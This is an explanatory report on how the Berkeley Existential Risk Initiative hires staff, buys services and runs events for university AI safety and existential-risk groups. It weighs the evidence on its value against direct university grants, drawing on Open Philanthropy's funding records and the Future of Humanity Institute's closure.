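# BERI's support for university safety researchers and the evidence on its results

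## How BERI supports university researchers

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an independent US charity that hires people, buys equipment and organises events for university researchers working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Despite its name, it is not part of the University of California, Berkeley. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath ran it from 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Elizabeth Cooper joined as deputy director in 2023 and was executive director by 2026, when BERI advertised her old job in *Deputy Director*.

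BERI's first university partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control and in line with human values.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave UC Berkeley money to launch CHAI, and in July 2017 it began to fund BERI's work with the centre. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so its early grants to BERI carry the older name.

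### How a direct grant reaches a researcher

A funder who wants to support a professor's work usually makes a direct grant to the university. The professor chooses what the money is for, but the university holds it and sets the rules for spending it. In *AI Adoption in Research Administration at Emerging Research Institutions*, the higher-education research organisation Ithaka S+R divides the staff work behind such grants into "pre-award" tasks, which a university must do to win the money, and "post-award" tasks, which it must do to spend it.

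At a typical US university, a central office reviews the proposal and its budget and accepts the grant on the university's behalf. The accounting staff then open an account for the project. To spend the money, the professor sends a request to the office that handles that kind of expense, such as human resources and payroll for a salary, or purchasing for goods and outside services. The purchasing office often deals only with suppliers the university has already registered. Someone also has to confirm that the expense fits the terms of the grant.

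The university takes a share of most grants for indirect costs, or overhead, which are administrative and building costs that no single project causes. At a rate of 10%, for example, a funder pays $110,000 for $100,000 of research spending. Private funders set or negotiate their own rates. For federal grants, the US government caps the administrative part at 26%. SRA International's *Importance of University-Based Research Part 3* (2025), an article from a society of research administrators, compares that cap with the growth in the rules that the administrative part is meant to pay for. It cites a count by COGR, an association of research universities, of 271 new or revised research policies and regulations since 1991, 62% of them from the last ten years. Administrators have an interest in showing that their workload is heavy, and many of these rules do not apply to private grants. But the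 same offices usually process private and federal money, so professors with private grants face the same waits.

### How a collaboration works

BERI uses the word "collaboration" for a standing arrangement to provide services to a particular university group or academic, who must first apply. In July 2023, it called for "trial collaborators", inviting applications from research groups and individual academics whose work fitted its mission. It said that those it selected to try out as collaborators would be eligible for free support and services. BERI has also tried out its own workers before giving them larger jobs. In its funding proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) described first testing contractors on small jobs, typically for two months.

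Once a collaboration is set up, researchers ask BERI for what they need. In 2017 the executive director consulted BERI's advisers and checked every task for its likely impact and "replaceability", which was practical for a new organisation with one partner. BERI later said that it instead vetted the group's mission for relevance to its own, then spent money on whatever the group needed to pursue that mission.

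BERI then makes the hire or purchase in its own name, and the person or equipment goes to the research group. Bernath, who posts on the EA Forum as sawyer (2022), wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that everyone BERI had hired since he arrived three years earlier worked inside a particular research group and had no part in running BERI.

Donors either fund BERI's work with a single named group or fund the programme as a whole. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy paid for machine learning engineers who would work only with CHAI. Funding for the whole programme lets BERI serve groups that bring no money of their own, and a 2023 grant from Open Philanthropy was meant to enlarge the next year's intake. Either way, BERI keeps a budget for each project. In the 2017 proposal, BERI expected to move money freely within the CHAI budget towards whichever roles turned out to be most useful,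 so that funds planned for an illustrator could pay for an engineer. It budgeted separately for its own running costs, which came to about 40% of the main sum it requested.

In April 2026, for example, BERI advertised for a part-time assistant to help Princeton University's Safe Robotics Laboratory, led by Jaime Fernández Fisac, with research operations, publications and outreach. BERI would hire the assistant for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, with a first term of six months. That comes to about $9,100 to $13,000 in wages for the term. BERI expected to extend the job, but only if fundraising succeeded.

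Researchers who leave a supported organisation can also lose BERI's help. In a survey BERI ran in January 2022, one respondent complained that they no longer qualified after leaving and had to take their operations elsewhere.

### Hiring an assistant at two days' notice

Hiring a research assistant illustrates the difference between the two routes. In the February 2022 EA Forum post *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), Bernath listed hiring one for a month on two days' notice as an example of what BERI does for researchers. He did not name the group or estimate how long its university would have needed, so the steps below are a reconstruction from how each route generally works.

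If the professor already has a direct grant with money available, she asks her department's administrator to create a temporary position. Human resources assigns it a job category and a pay rate, and may have to advertise it. Staff check the candidate's right to work and add the new employee to the payroll system, and the accounting office confirms that the grant allows the cost. The administrator closes the position four weeks later. Each step is reasonable and can be quick, but the offices act in turn, and a four-week job can need nearly as much paperwork as a four-year one. Two days is very little time for this process, though a student already on the university's payroll could probably start sooner.

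With BERI, the professor writes to her contact there. The contact confirms that the task serves the group's research and that the collaboration's budget can cover a month's pay, then agrees terms with the assistant and sends a contract. The assistant starts work under the professor's direction. BERI pays the wages and charges them to the collaboration. Most of the time saving would come from having one small organisation make all of these decisions.

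BERI has to obey employment and tax law like any other employer. It must decide, for instance, whether the assistant counts as an employee or an independent contractor under AB 5, a strict California statute. In its 2026 advertisement, BERI lists AB 5 among the things a new deputy director should expect to learn. Hiring through BERI therefore avoids the university's own procedures but still involves the legal ones. Two days' notice also presumably means that someone already had a candidate in mind. For the Princeton job, by contrast, BERI had to advertise and take applications.

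In 2017 CHAI needed someone to maintain its website and began hiring a contractor through UC Berkeley. In the meantime, BERI lent CHAI a web developer. Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student who had built and previously maintained the site, wrote that the developer usually finished requests the same day and needed almost no oversight. Her statement appears in BERI's own funding request, which does not include how long the university's hiring process took.

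### What researchers ask for

Much of BERI's service is finding and paying skilled people for short or part-time work. Bernath's 2022 list includes software engineers, graphic designers, web developers and copy editors. The 2017 proposal includes narrower roles, such as a machine learning engineer to reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code, and a typesetter for LaTeX, the software most computer scientists use to format their papers. BERI also pays contractors in other countries.

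sawyer mentions that BERI buys monthly software subscriptions and goods from suppliers that a university does not support. BERI's call for applications (2022) also lists equipment, food and an Uber account for travel. Many researchers pay for a taxi or a subscription themselves and claim the money back. When BERI pays, they don't have to file a claim.

BERI also helps run events. In 2017 CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside normal working hours, when UC Berkeley's staff were not available to set it up. BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, who was available. Gianna Kone, a Berkeley administrator who worked with Russell, welcomed the help and wrote that a regular partner who knew the university's contacts and policies could fill such gaps in future.

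### From one centre to many groups

BERI received a first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in March 2017, a month after its incorporation. In the payout report *March 2017* (2017), the fund's manager described BERI as a new body, independent of any university so that it could help several organisations and move faster than a university could. Its regular staff was very small at first. Critch, a full-time researcher, wanted to spend at most one day a week as its unpaid director, and the others were a part-time operations manager and a part-time IT consultant. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the page for its July 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected BERI to hire contractors and part-time employees for CHAI and thought it plausible that BERI would later help other academic institutions in similar ways.

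BERI also made grants for a while. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists grants from September 2017 onwards to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the same field. BERI later closed its grants programme, and university support became its main activity.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave BERI a general support grant (money it could spend on any part of its work) to help it establish new collaborations. In May of that year, BERI opened applications to university groups and individual researchers beyond its existing partners, and it repeated the call in each of the next three years. Before 2020, its partners had been at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge; Stanford and MIT appear in the 2022 call. The core staff grew much more slowly than the list of partners. Bernath was the only full-time member until 2023, when, according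 to BERI (2024), the team doubled to two and took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year.

Most recently, BERI has changed the mix of clients it presents on its home page. On an earlier version it called work with university research groups its "primary focus", but on the 2026 version it puts "fiscally sponsored projects" beside university collaborations. In fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives and manages money for a project that is not a legal entity. A university group can already spend money through its university, and BERI gives it a second way to do so. A sponsored project might be a fellowship or a policy initiative that belongs to no institution, so BERI acts as its legal entity, accepting donations, signing contracts and answering to the tax authorities. The daily tasks are much the same, but BERI carries more of the responsibility. BERI's recent totals for groups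 supported and money spent include both kinds of client, so they overstate its support for universities.

### What the work consists of

BERI's staff log their hours closely. In October 2024 Cooper, then deputy director, published her figures for the previous twelve months in a post meant to attract applicants for a second deputy position (elizabethcooper (2024), in *BERI is Hiring*). The 2026 advertisement gives a similar breakdown of what BERI expects from a new deputy by the end of the first year.

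| Kind of work | Cooper's time, year to October 2024 | Expected of a new deputy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support of collaborations | 35% | 35% |
| General management and administration | 23% | 25% |
| Finance | 15% | 15% |
| External communications | 8% | 10% |
| Professional development | 5% | 5% |
| Everything else, including fundraising and personnel | 14% | 10% |

Direct support means check-in calls with researchers, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchases. It took about a third of Cooper's time, more than any other item. Some of the remaining time went to running BERI as a separate charity, with its own board meetings and annual audit. Cooper also did finance work that helped researchers less visibly, such as approving credit card charges and calculating how long the money will last, both of which a collaboration needs to run.

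These are one person's hours in a core team of two. They leave out the engineers and assistants BERI employs in research groups, so the 35% doesn't measure the share of BERI's spending that reaches researchers. Over two weeks, elizabethcooper logged 80 entries, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours. She attributed about half of BERI's work to known deadlines, such as those for accounts and funding proposals. The other half was responding to new requests from collaborators, developing new ideas, and doing tasks that staff had been putting off.

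## The argument for support from outside the university

In the 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI made its case for working from outside the university. BERI was only a few months old, so it argued mainly from what a small charity can do more easily than a university. Some of its claims depend only on the university being slow, while others also depend on BERI choosing good researchers to help and good people to help them.

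### Short trials

BERI counted its two-month trials of contractors, which it called "try before we buy", among its advantages over university research groups. It expected to try a few people in each role before finding someone capable, reliable and communicative, and it budgeted for that.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University group that BERI helped, had to hire very differently. FHI studied existential risk and other large questions about humanity's future until it closed in 2024. Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that firing people was "basically impossible" within the university. FHI therefore gave new staff contracts of two or three years and let them run out if the person did not fit. By his rough estimate, it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. A two-month trial can reveal a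 hiring mistake at much lower cost, but it suits web developers, who produce work to judge within weeks, better than researchers in a new field, who may need a year.

A trial also requires someone qualified to judge the contractor's work. BERI's staff can tell whether a contractor is reliable, but usually only a researcher can tell whether a machine learning engineer has reproduced a result correctly. That researcher then spends time supervising people who may not stay. Good contractors may also turn down two months' work with no promise of more. BERI told Open Philanthropy that it was hard to operate when it couldn't assure contractors that it had money for at least a year of work.

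### Speed and freedom to spend

In 2017 BERI said that larger institutions often found it much harder to make decisions quickly. In January 2024 it went beyond the claim that universities are slow, describing its services as help with tasks that are "difficult or impossible" through university administration. Whether a task is difficult or impossible matters a lot to a donor. If the university could never have done it, BERI's help made it happen, but if the university would have done it slowly, the value of BERI's help depends on how much time it saved.

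Being small also makes BERI vulnerable, because one resignation or one busy month can delay its work for every group at once. In July 2022, when sawyer was still running BERI alone, he listed 22 research groups that it worked with. By January 2024 a core staff of two was working with 37. In 2026 BERI advertised the deputy director's job as covering what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation. BERI could reduce the risk with more staff and more written procedures, but these would make it slower.

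BERI also said that it had few restrictions on what it could fund. It hoped eventually to offer researchers almost any amenity that a company gives its staff, including office snacks, ergonomic desks, grants for visiting researchers, and courses in mathematics and computer science. Universities sometimes block small comforts. According to Sandberg, regulations prevented FHI's members from using its nap room. But freedom to spend is only useful to people with good judgement, since the money for snacks could also pay for an engineer. BERI must still spend its money on its charitable purpose, and it must use money donated for work with a particular group on that group.

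### Work that does not advance an academic career

Young academics are mainly rewarded for written research, so a doctoral student who spends six months building software for her lab may harm her prospects. A contractor who wants a job in industry can show the same software to employers. BERI used this difference to argue for hiring engineers to work with CHAI, which wanted to develop AI virtual assistant software as part of its research.

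In November 2021, for example, BERI advertised for a full-time machine learning engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The engineer would write a software library for Seldonian algorithms, which are machine learning algorithms designed to keep the probability of a specified unwanted behaviour below a chosen limit. BERI hoped researchers and companies would use it. A tool like this can be more useful than another paper, but writing and maintaining it usually earns an academic less credit.

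This argument would hold even at an efficient university, because the problem comes from what academic employers reward. It therefore mostly supports hiring engineers, and only partly supports hiring them through BERI. Many universities employ their own software engineers. BERI's particular contribution would be to share people between groups. It hoped to build a network of contractors, so that a lab with three days of work for an illustrator would not have to employ one. This requires BERI to find good contractors and researchers to ask for things worth making. Contractors also take some knowledge with them when they leave. At Amherst, BERI had enough money to fund the engineer for at least a year and would have to raise more to keep the engineer longer.

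### Morale

In the proposal, BERI contrasted "feeling like a typical academic" with feeling deeply supported by the people around you. It wanted researchers to know that someone believed in their work enough to make a special effort for them. In 2022, Bernath, writing as sawyer, said that BERI improves morale by unblocking projects that researchers care about but cannot easily do through the university.

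Bernath's version is a consequence of speed, and a helpful departmental administrator could have the same effect. The 2017 version depends on helpers who share the researchers' goals. Sandberg gives it some support, writing that most of FHI's really successful operations staff took part in its research discussions and in writing papers. But those people worked for FHI inside Oxford, so a group does not need an outside charity to find committed staff. Such people are also scarce, and a service body may compete for them with the groups it serves. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported in its third-quarter update that Kyle Scott, who had been central to its operations for several years, was leaving for BERI. He was moving back to the United States, so he might have left anyway.

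Researchers can be satisfied with BERI's help without doing useful research. BERI acknowledged this when it said that it would treat its collaborators' satisfaction as a sign of success only "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". The rest of its case also depends on that choice, because speeding up a poor project does not make it useful.

BERI at least knows whom it is helping, and it can stop helping a group whose work has changed. In the EA Forum discussion *The role of academia in AI safety*, one commenter pointed out that funding a project led by a particular professor, such as Russell, is very different from endowing a university professorship in the field. A university that receives an endowment chooses the professor, and may choose someone whose interests differ from the donor's.

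### Critch on trust

In October 2017, Critch published *What we're thinking about as we grow - ethics, oversight, and getting things done* on BERI's blog. According to Timelines Wiki, the post's section on ethics referred to two essays from his personal blog on what he calls "deserving trust".

In May of that year, Critch had defined this in *Deserving Trust, II* as doing what the people who trusted you would have wanted, even if they can no longer observe or punish you. He compared it to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a being that is very good at predicting people offers you two boxes. One holds a small prize, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if the being predicted that you would leave the small prize behind. The money is already there or it isn't by the time you choose, but the people who take only the second box are the ones who find it full. Critch argued that trust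 works similarly, because people who know you well decide whether to trust you now by imagining how you would behave later. He insisted that deserving trust was different from protecting a reputation, and he gave disingenuous grant applications as an example of academic behaviour he did not want from his colleagues.

Critch was writing about his own and his colleagues' conduct, and did not propose replacing university rules with trust. But his idea fits BERI's position, because a donor who pays BERI instead of a university gives up some of the university's controls and relies more on the people in charge. The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said BERI's first grant was made partly because he knew Critch and believed he could make the project work.

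Outsiders cannot easily check how someone behaves when nobody is looking, and even honest people can have divided loyalties. Critch worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, so in BERI's early days the person who chose its tasks also worked for its main client. This probably helped him understand what CHAI needed, and there is no sign that he misused his position. But a university would normally want somebody else to approve the spending in this situation.

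### What the rules are for

University rules slow researchers down, but most of them protect someone. If a university has to advertise a job, people the professor has never met can apply. Purchasing rules make it harder to overpay a supplier or favour a friend. Dismissal rules protect staff from an unreasonable supervisor. When BERI hires an assistant at two days' notice, the professor gets help quickly, but other candidates have little chance to apply. That seems a reasonable trade for a month's work, but it is harder to defend for a job that lasts years and helps start a career.

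However, formal rules do not guarantee fair hiring. Sandberg wrote that Oxford's insistence on conventional academic backgrounds had in practice kept FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. Senior researchers from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to appoint.

BERI has its own controls. Its *Transparency* page provides bylaws with a conflict-of-interest policy, a code of conduct for employees and contractors, tax filings, and audited accounts for most years. Staff can complain anonymously to an outside professional mediator. These measures cover much of what a donor would worry about, but they have limits. An audit can confirm that BERI paid an engineer's wages, but it cannot show whether the group needed the engineer or whether a better candidate would have applied. It is also hard for a core team of two to have different people request, approve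 and make each payment. BERI incorporated a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, in January 2018, but this was to add oversight of its grantmaking.

There are also objections to working around universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about the field's move away from academia, says the move may have been inevitable because AI research came to need so much money, but that this doesn't make it good. That criticism applies less to BERI, since the researchers it helps stay at their universities. Another possible objection is that BERI reduces the pressure on universities to reform. A professor who can send her purchases to BERI has less reason to complain about the purchasing office, and colleagues without that option keep waiting. But one professor's complaints rarely change a university's purchasing rules, so this effect is probably small.

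### Whether other causes need a BERI

If universities are slow for everyone, researchers on global poverty or animal welfare should want the same service. Bernath asked on the EA Forum in February 2022 whether they did, and suggested reasons they might not. Perhaps universities did more high-impact work on existential risk than on other causes, or similar organisations already existed. He also wondered whether researchers on existential risk attempted stranger projects that university systems handled poorly, but thought this unlikely.

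Peter Wildeford replied that, as far as he could tell, most university research within effective altruism was longtermist, meaning it aimed to improve the far future. In other causes he could think of only one or two professors in a department, or large programmes with weaker links to the movement, and he knew of no equivalent to FHI. Bernath answered that a service like BERI's could also help individual professors, as BERI already did.

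Aaron Gertler suggested asking J-PAL, a research centre based at MIT that works with hundreds of researchers on poverty. He thought J-PAL provided some support of this kind, but guessed that much of its work differed from BERI's. Bernath had not asked J-PAL but liked the idea.

Wildeford's point about where effective altruists work would explain why their donors pay for an organisation like BERI in one field and not in others, even if professors in every field face the same delays. Gertler's example raises the possibility that a large centre inside a university can provide some of these services itself. But this was a short exchange of impressions. Neither reply was about how slow universities are, and no poverty or animal welfare researcher described what they needed.

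### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI is a harder test of this argument, because its administrative problems were severe and it had outside help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2017 FHI's director of research, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, said he hoped Oxford would benefit from BERI's help as BERI grew. FHI and BERI were already planning a few small projects.

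By then, FHI was limited more by university administration than by money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Sandberg wrote that a large part of this remained unspent because the Faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them altogether. He also wrote that staff jokingly measured work in "Oxfords". One Oxford was the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

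The Faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020. Many FHI researchers left over the following years, and from 2022 FHI could no longer update its website. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds".

This strongly supports BERI's claim that a university can be too slow to use the money it has. BERI could have got around some of the delays, for example by paying a contractor or buying equipment. But it could not have spent the £13.3 million that Oxford already held, so a donor would have had to give BERI new money. It also could not appoint anyone to an Oxford post, renew a contract, lift the freeze or award a degree. FHI needed these powers more than most groups did, because much of its work was employing researchers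 and, from 2018, funding doctoral students.

FHI also made mistakes that an outside body could not have corrected. Sandberg wrote that it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew to about 40 staff. Outside help might even worsen relations with a faculty that came to see it as a way of evading its rules, though there is no evidence that this happened at Oxford. Sandberg warned that his history was neither unbiased nor complete, and he did not give the Faculty's reasons for the freeze.

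FHI's largest team, its AI governance researchers, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Centre could then hire whom it liked, but it had to raise its own money and run its own administration.

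## Open Philanthropy's reasons and its direct grants compared

Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000 to get BERI started. In March 2017 the fund gave $14,838, all the money it had, and a donors' group and a personal charitable account supplied the rest. BERI had no results to judge yet. The fund's manager trusted Critch, thought the basic idea made sense, and liked to help people try out reasonable ideas. He also believed he could check in after a year or two to see roughly how helpful BERI had been.

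He also saw himself as a natural first funder for new projects, so he "did not check much" whether anyone else would have paid. That seems reasonable for a small experiment, but it leaves unclear what would have happened without his grant. His decision is evidence that someone who knew the founder thought the plan was worth testing, but he could not yet know whether it worked.

### What Open Philanthropy has said about BERI

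Four months later, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant to BERI, which had about $50,000 on hand, pledged or borrowed when it applied. The $403,890 grant covered BERI's main request in full, but not its "stretch" request for another $245,810 to pay contractors.

Open Philanthropy published its fullest explanation with this grant. It had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services, and it considered BERI valuable insofar as BERI could provide such services to CHAI. This case is narrower than BERI's own, which also included morale and short trials of contractors. Open Philanthropy presented its view only as an impression and gave no example of a purchase that UC Berkeley had delayed or refused, though it published BERI's proposal, which contained two testimonials from Berkeley. BERI's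 staff reviewed the explanation before it appeared. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, also reviewed it but did not write it, so it may omit much of what persuaded him.

BERI's 18-month budget ended around January 2019. That month Open Philanthropy gave another $250,000 for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI. It had talked to "various professors and students" and believed that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. The professors and students were in a good position to know what CHAI lacked, but researchers have little reason to turn down free help. Even if CHAI needed engineers, the university, rather than BERI, could have employed them. Open Philanthropy did not report whether the contractors it had already paid for had been useful.

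Since then, Open Philanthropy has mostly stated only what each grant is for. In October 2023, when it paid to expand BERI's university programme, it also said the services would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", the same words BERI had used in its July call for trial collaborators. Open Philanthropy probably took the description from BERI, so the statement adds little as an independent judgement.

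Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any review of what its grants to BERI achieved. It may know much more than it has published, because in 2017 BERI planned to share records of its work with funders in confidence and keep them off its website. The records would cover the requests BERI received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied researchers were. BERI also hoped to include estimates of the hours it saved researchers or the interruptions it prevented.

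Open Philanthropy explained some of its other grants at length. When it gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI in 2016, it published Russell's expected budget, his other sources of money and a numerical forecast. It gave a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Outsiders could check whether this happened, although a single forecast at 50% can't prove the forecaster right or wrong.

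In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed CHAI's direct funding with a five-year grant that now stands at $11,955,246, and it explained that decision in a few sentences too. The short explanations for its BERI grants therefore do not show that it took BERI less seriously.

### The grants to BERI and what renewals show

The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants to BERI for CHAI and for BERI's university work in general. Where a grant's exact date is uncertain, the table gives the earlier grant it followed.

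| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI | $403,890 |
| January 2019 | Machine learning engineers for CHAI | $250,000 |
| November 2019 | Machine learning researchers and other support for CHAI | $705,000 |
| January 2020 | General support | $150,000 |
| After January 2020 | General support | $100,000 |
| After November 2019 | Computing cluster for CHAI | $1,126,160 |
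| After February 2022 | CHAI internships | $1,050,000 (at first $500,000) |
| October 2023 | University collaboration programme | $70,000 |

Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI add up to about $3.9 million, of which about $3.5 million was for work with CHAI. BERI received only $320,000 for general support and its wider university programme. Open Philanthropy has therefore used BERI mainly to support CHAI.

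Open Philanthropy has also sent small sums through BERI to other groups. It lists $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads. Grants of this size suit BERI well because universities require almost as much paperwork for small grants as for large ones.

Open Philanthropy could see private records and could have stopped funding BERI, so it probably would not have continued for so long if BERI had wasted the money or failed to find contractors. The repeated grants are therefore some evidence that BERI did what it promised, but much weaker evidence that the research improved.

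Most of these grants depended on Open Philanthropy's opinion of CHAI. A donor who thinks Russell's centre is important will keep paying for its engineers and computers as long as the organisation providing them is competent. Many of the grants also paid for something new. For example, Open Philanthropy funded the cluster to give CHAI its own computers and a part-time system administrator. CHAI's need for computing power could justify that grant even if its earlier engineers had achieved little.

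The internships are a better test because Open Philanthropy increased its spending on them. It first gave $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. By May 2025 it had more than doubled the amount, still over two years. The increase suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with how BERI ran the internships, or at least that CHAI wanted more of them. But it is not evidence of what the interns would have done otherwise, or of whether UC Berkeley could have paid them just as well.

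Other donors also kept giving to BERI. According to the EA Forum's entry on BERI, by July 2022 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had given it more than $7 million, over twice as much as Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $1.6 million. In such a small field, these donors may well have relied on the same people's opinions, which would make their support weaker evidence than if each had judged BERI independently.

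### What Open Philanthropy paid universities for

Open Philanthropy clearly did not regard BERI as a replacement for UC Berkeley. Its grants to the university for CHAI in 2016, 2019 and 2021 totalled about $17.7 million, roughly five times what it gave BERI for work with the centre.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant was for something only a university could provide, an academic centre that would help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps choose careers in it, and that would establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy also considered what would happen without its grant. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other funders, but most of it was already allocated or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. It did not publish a similar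 analysis of what CHAI would have done without BERI.

In November 2019 Open Philanthropy funded CHAI both directly, through UC Berkeley, and through BERI. Dewey investigated both grants. UC Berkeley received $200,000 over two years, which CHAI planned to spend on research by graduate students and postdocs. BERI received $705,000 to hire machine learning researchers for CHAI for one year and to provide the centre with other support for two years. The division makes sense because BERI cannot award degrees or academic posts. These grants are probably the best evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought BERI was for, since it was choosing between the two routes for the same centre in the same month.

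It has split its support for other work as well:

| Work | Date | Through BERI | To the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | November 2019 | $705,000 | $200,000 |
| AI standards | July 2021 | $300,000 | $25,000 |
| AI standards | April 2022 | $210,000 | $20,000 |
| AI standards and risk management | February 2024 | $713,000 | $200,000 |
| Existential Risk Laboratory | 2025 | about $136,000 | about $245,000 |

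The university partner in the standards work was the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at UC Berkeley. In July 2021 Open Philanthropy paid BERI to help develop AI safety standards and put them into practice, and made a small gift to the university for the centre's related work. It made a second grant to BERI and a second gift to the centre in April 2022. In 2024 it gave BERI the largest of the standards grants and gave the centre $200,000.

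BERI received about five-sixths of the money over the three rounds. That is a surprisingly large share for a service organisation, but most of the cost of writing standards is the writers' pay, and the writers need not hold academic posts. BERI's highest-paid employee in 2023, a senior policy analyst, earned about $205,000 including benefits, according to the tax return on Siviq, a website that reproduces charities' filings. A grant of $210,000 would therefore cover little more than one such employee for a year.

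The Existential Risk Laboratory runs a summer research fellowship for students at the University of Chicago. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago*, a copy of an entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database, lists a total of $380,800 for the university and BERI. The university received most of this, about $245,000, even though a summer fellowship is the kind of short project that BERI should handle well.

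Open Philanthropy has also funded the InterACT Lab, Anca Dragan's research group at Berkeley, mainly through the university. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley* records a $775,000 gift to the university for the lab in February 2025. The lab's grant through BERI was $59,400.

### One professor who did without BERI

Open Philanthropy's direct support for Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes BERI look less necessary. *UC Berkeley*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, reports that the university received $1,111,000 in December 2019 for research he would lead. Open Philanthropy expected him to spend it on students over three years. Direct grants, rather than BERI, usually cover students because their pay and fees go through the university anyway.

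Open Philanthropy also gave Steinhardt himself $100,000 for his lab's operational support, so he could pay for help without using the university or BERI. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy had another way to avoid university administration. A grant to an individual can be quick and flexible, but the professor has to find and pay the helpers and deal with the tax, which BERI would have done for Steinhardt.

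The use of BERI for computing is harder to explain. CHAI got its cluster through BERI, but in May 2025 Good Ventures recorded a grant of $2,587,634 over three years directly to UC Berkeley for computing power for Steinhardt's lab. The university could evidently handle a purchase more than twice as large as the cluster. BERI may have been more useful to CHAI because CHAI was setting up a new cluster and needed someone to manage it. Speed may matter less for a purchase that a lab plans years ahead, and a large university already has staff who buy expensive equipment.

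The grants therefore suggest a rough pattern. Open Philanthropy has funded students, postdocs and long-term academic programmes through universities, and engineers, interns and policy staff mostly through BERI. It has paid for computing through both.

### The price of each route

BERI looked expensive in 2017, when its budget for the next year and a half included $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for CHAI's contractors. That was 67 cents for core operations for every dollar for contractors. The core budget would pay for a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer and editor.

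UC Berkeley would have charged less. The university negotiates an indirect cost rate with the federal government. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) gives Berkeley's rate for on-campus research in 2017–18 as 57%, which would have added about $137,600 if applied to the whole contractor budget. The rate has since risen. *Contracts & Grants*, from Berkeley's Lawrence Hall of Science, gives 60.5% for research and 40% for other sponsored activities. These rates exclude some costs, such as large equipment, so the true charge is often a lower percentage of the full budget.

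But Open Philanthropy does not pay these rates. By 2024 its *Policy on Indirect Costs* limited universities' indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, and Coefficient Giving's policy of the same name keeps that limit. At 10%, the university could have added at most $24,140 to CHAI's contractor budget, less than a sixth of BERI's core costs. The current policy also forbids universities to charge indirect costs on money they pass to subcontractors, which makes it cheaper for a professor to use an outside firm through the university.

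A low cap on overhead may contribute slightly to the delays that donors later pay BERI to avoid. If a university spends more than 10% on administering a grant and housing the people it pays for, it has to find the difference elsewhere, which leaves less money for the administrators whose slowness donors complain about.

BERI's 2017 budget is a poor guide to what its help cost later, because much of the cost of running BERI, including accounts, payroll and a manager, did not depend on how many partners it had. If Open Philanthropy had also funded the stretch request, BERI would have spent $487,210 on contractors with the same core budget, and the 67 cents would have fallen to 33. The core staff were also supposed to look for new partners, so CHAI's first grants partly paid for a service that other groups would use later.

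BERI's spending grew from $668,662 in 2017 to $6,952,488 in 2023. According to Siviq, BERI classed $742,769 of its 2023 spending, or 10.7%, as management costs. More than half of that, $389,745, was grant money that BERI returned, not a cost of running an office. Without it, management costs were about 5.4% of the remaining spending. In 2024, according to Siviq, they were $413,157 out of $7,565,461, or 5.5%.

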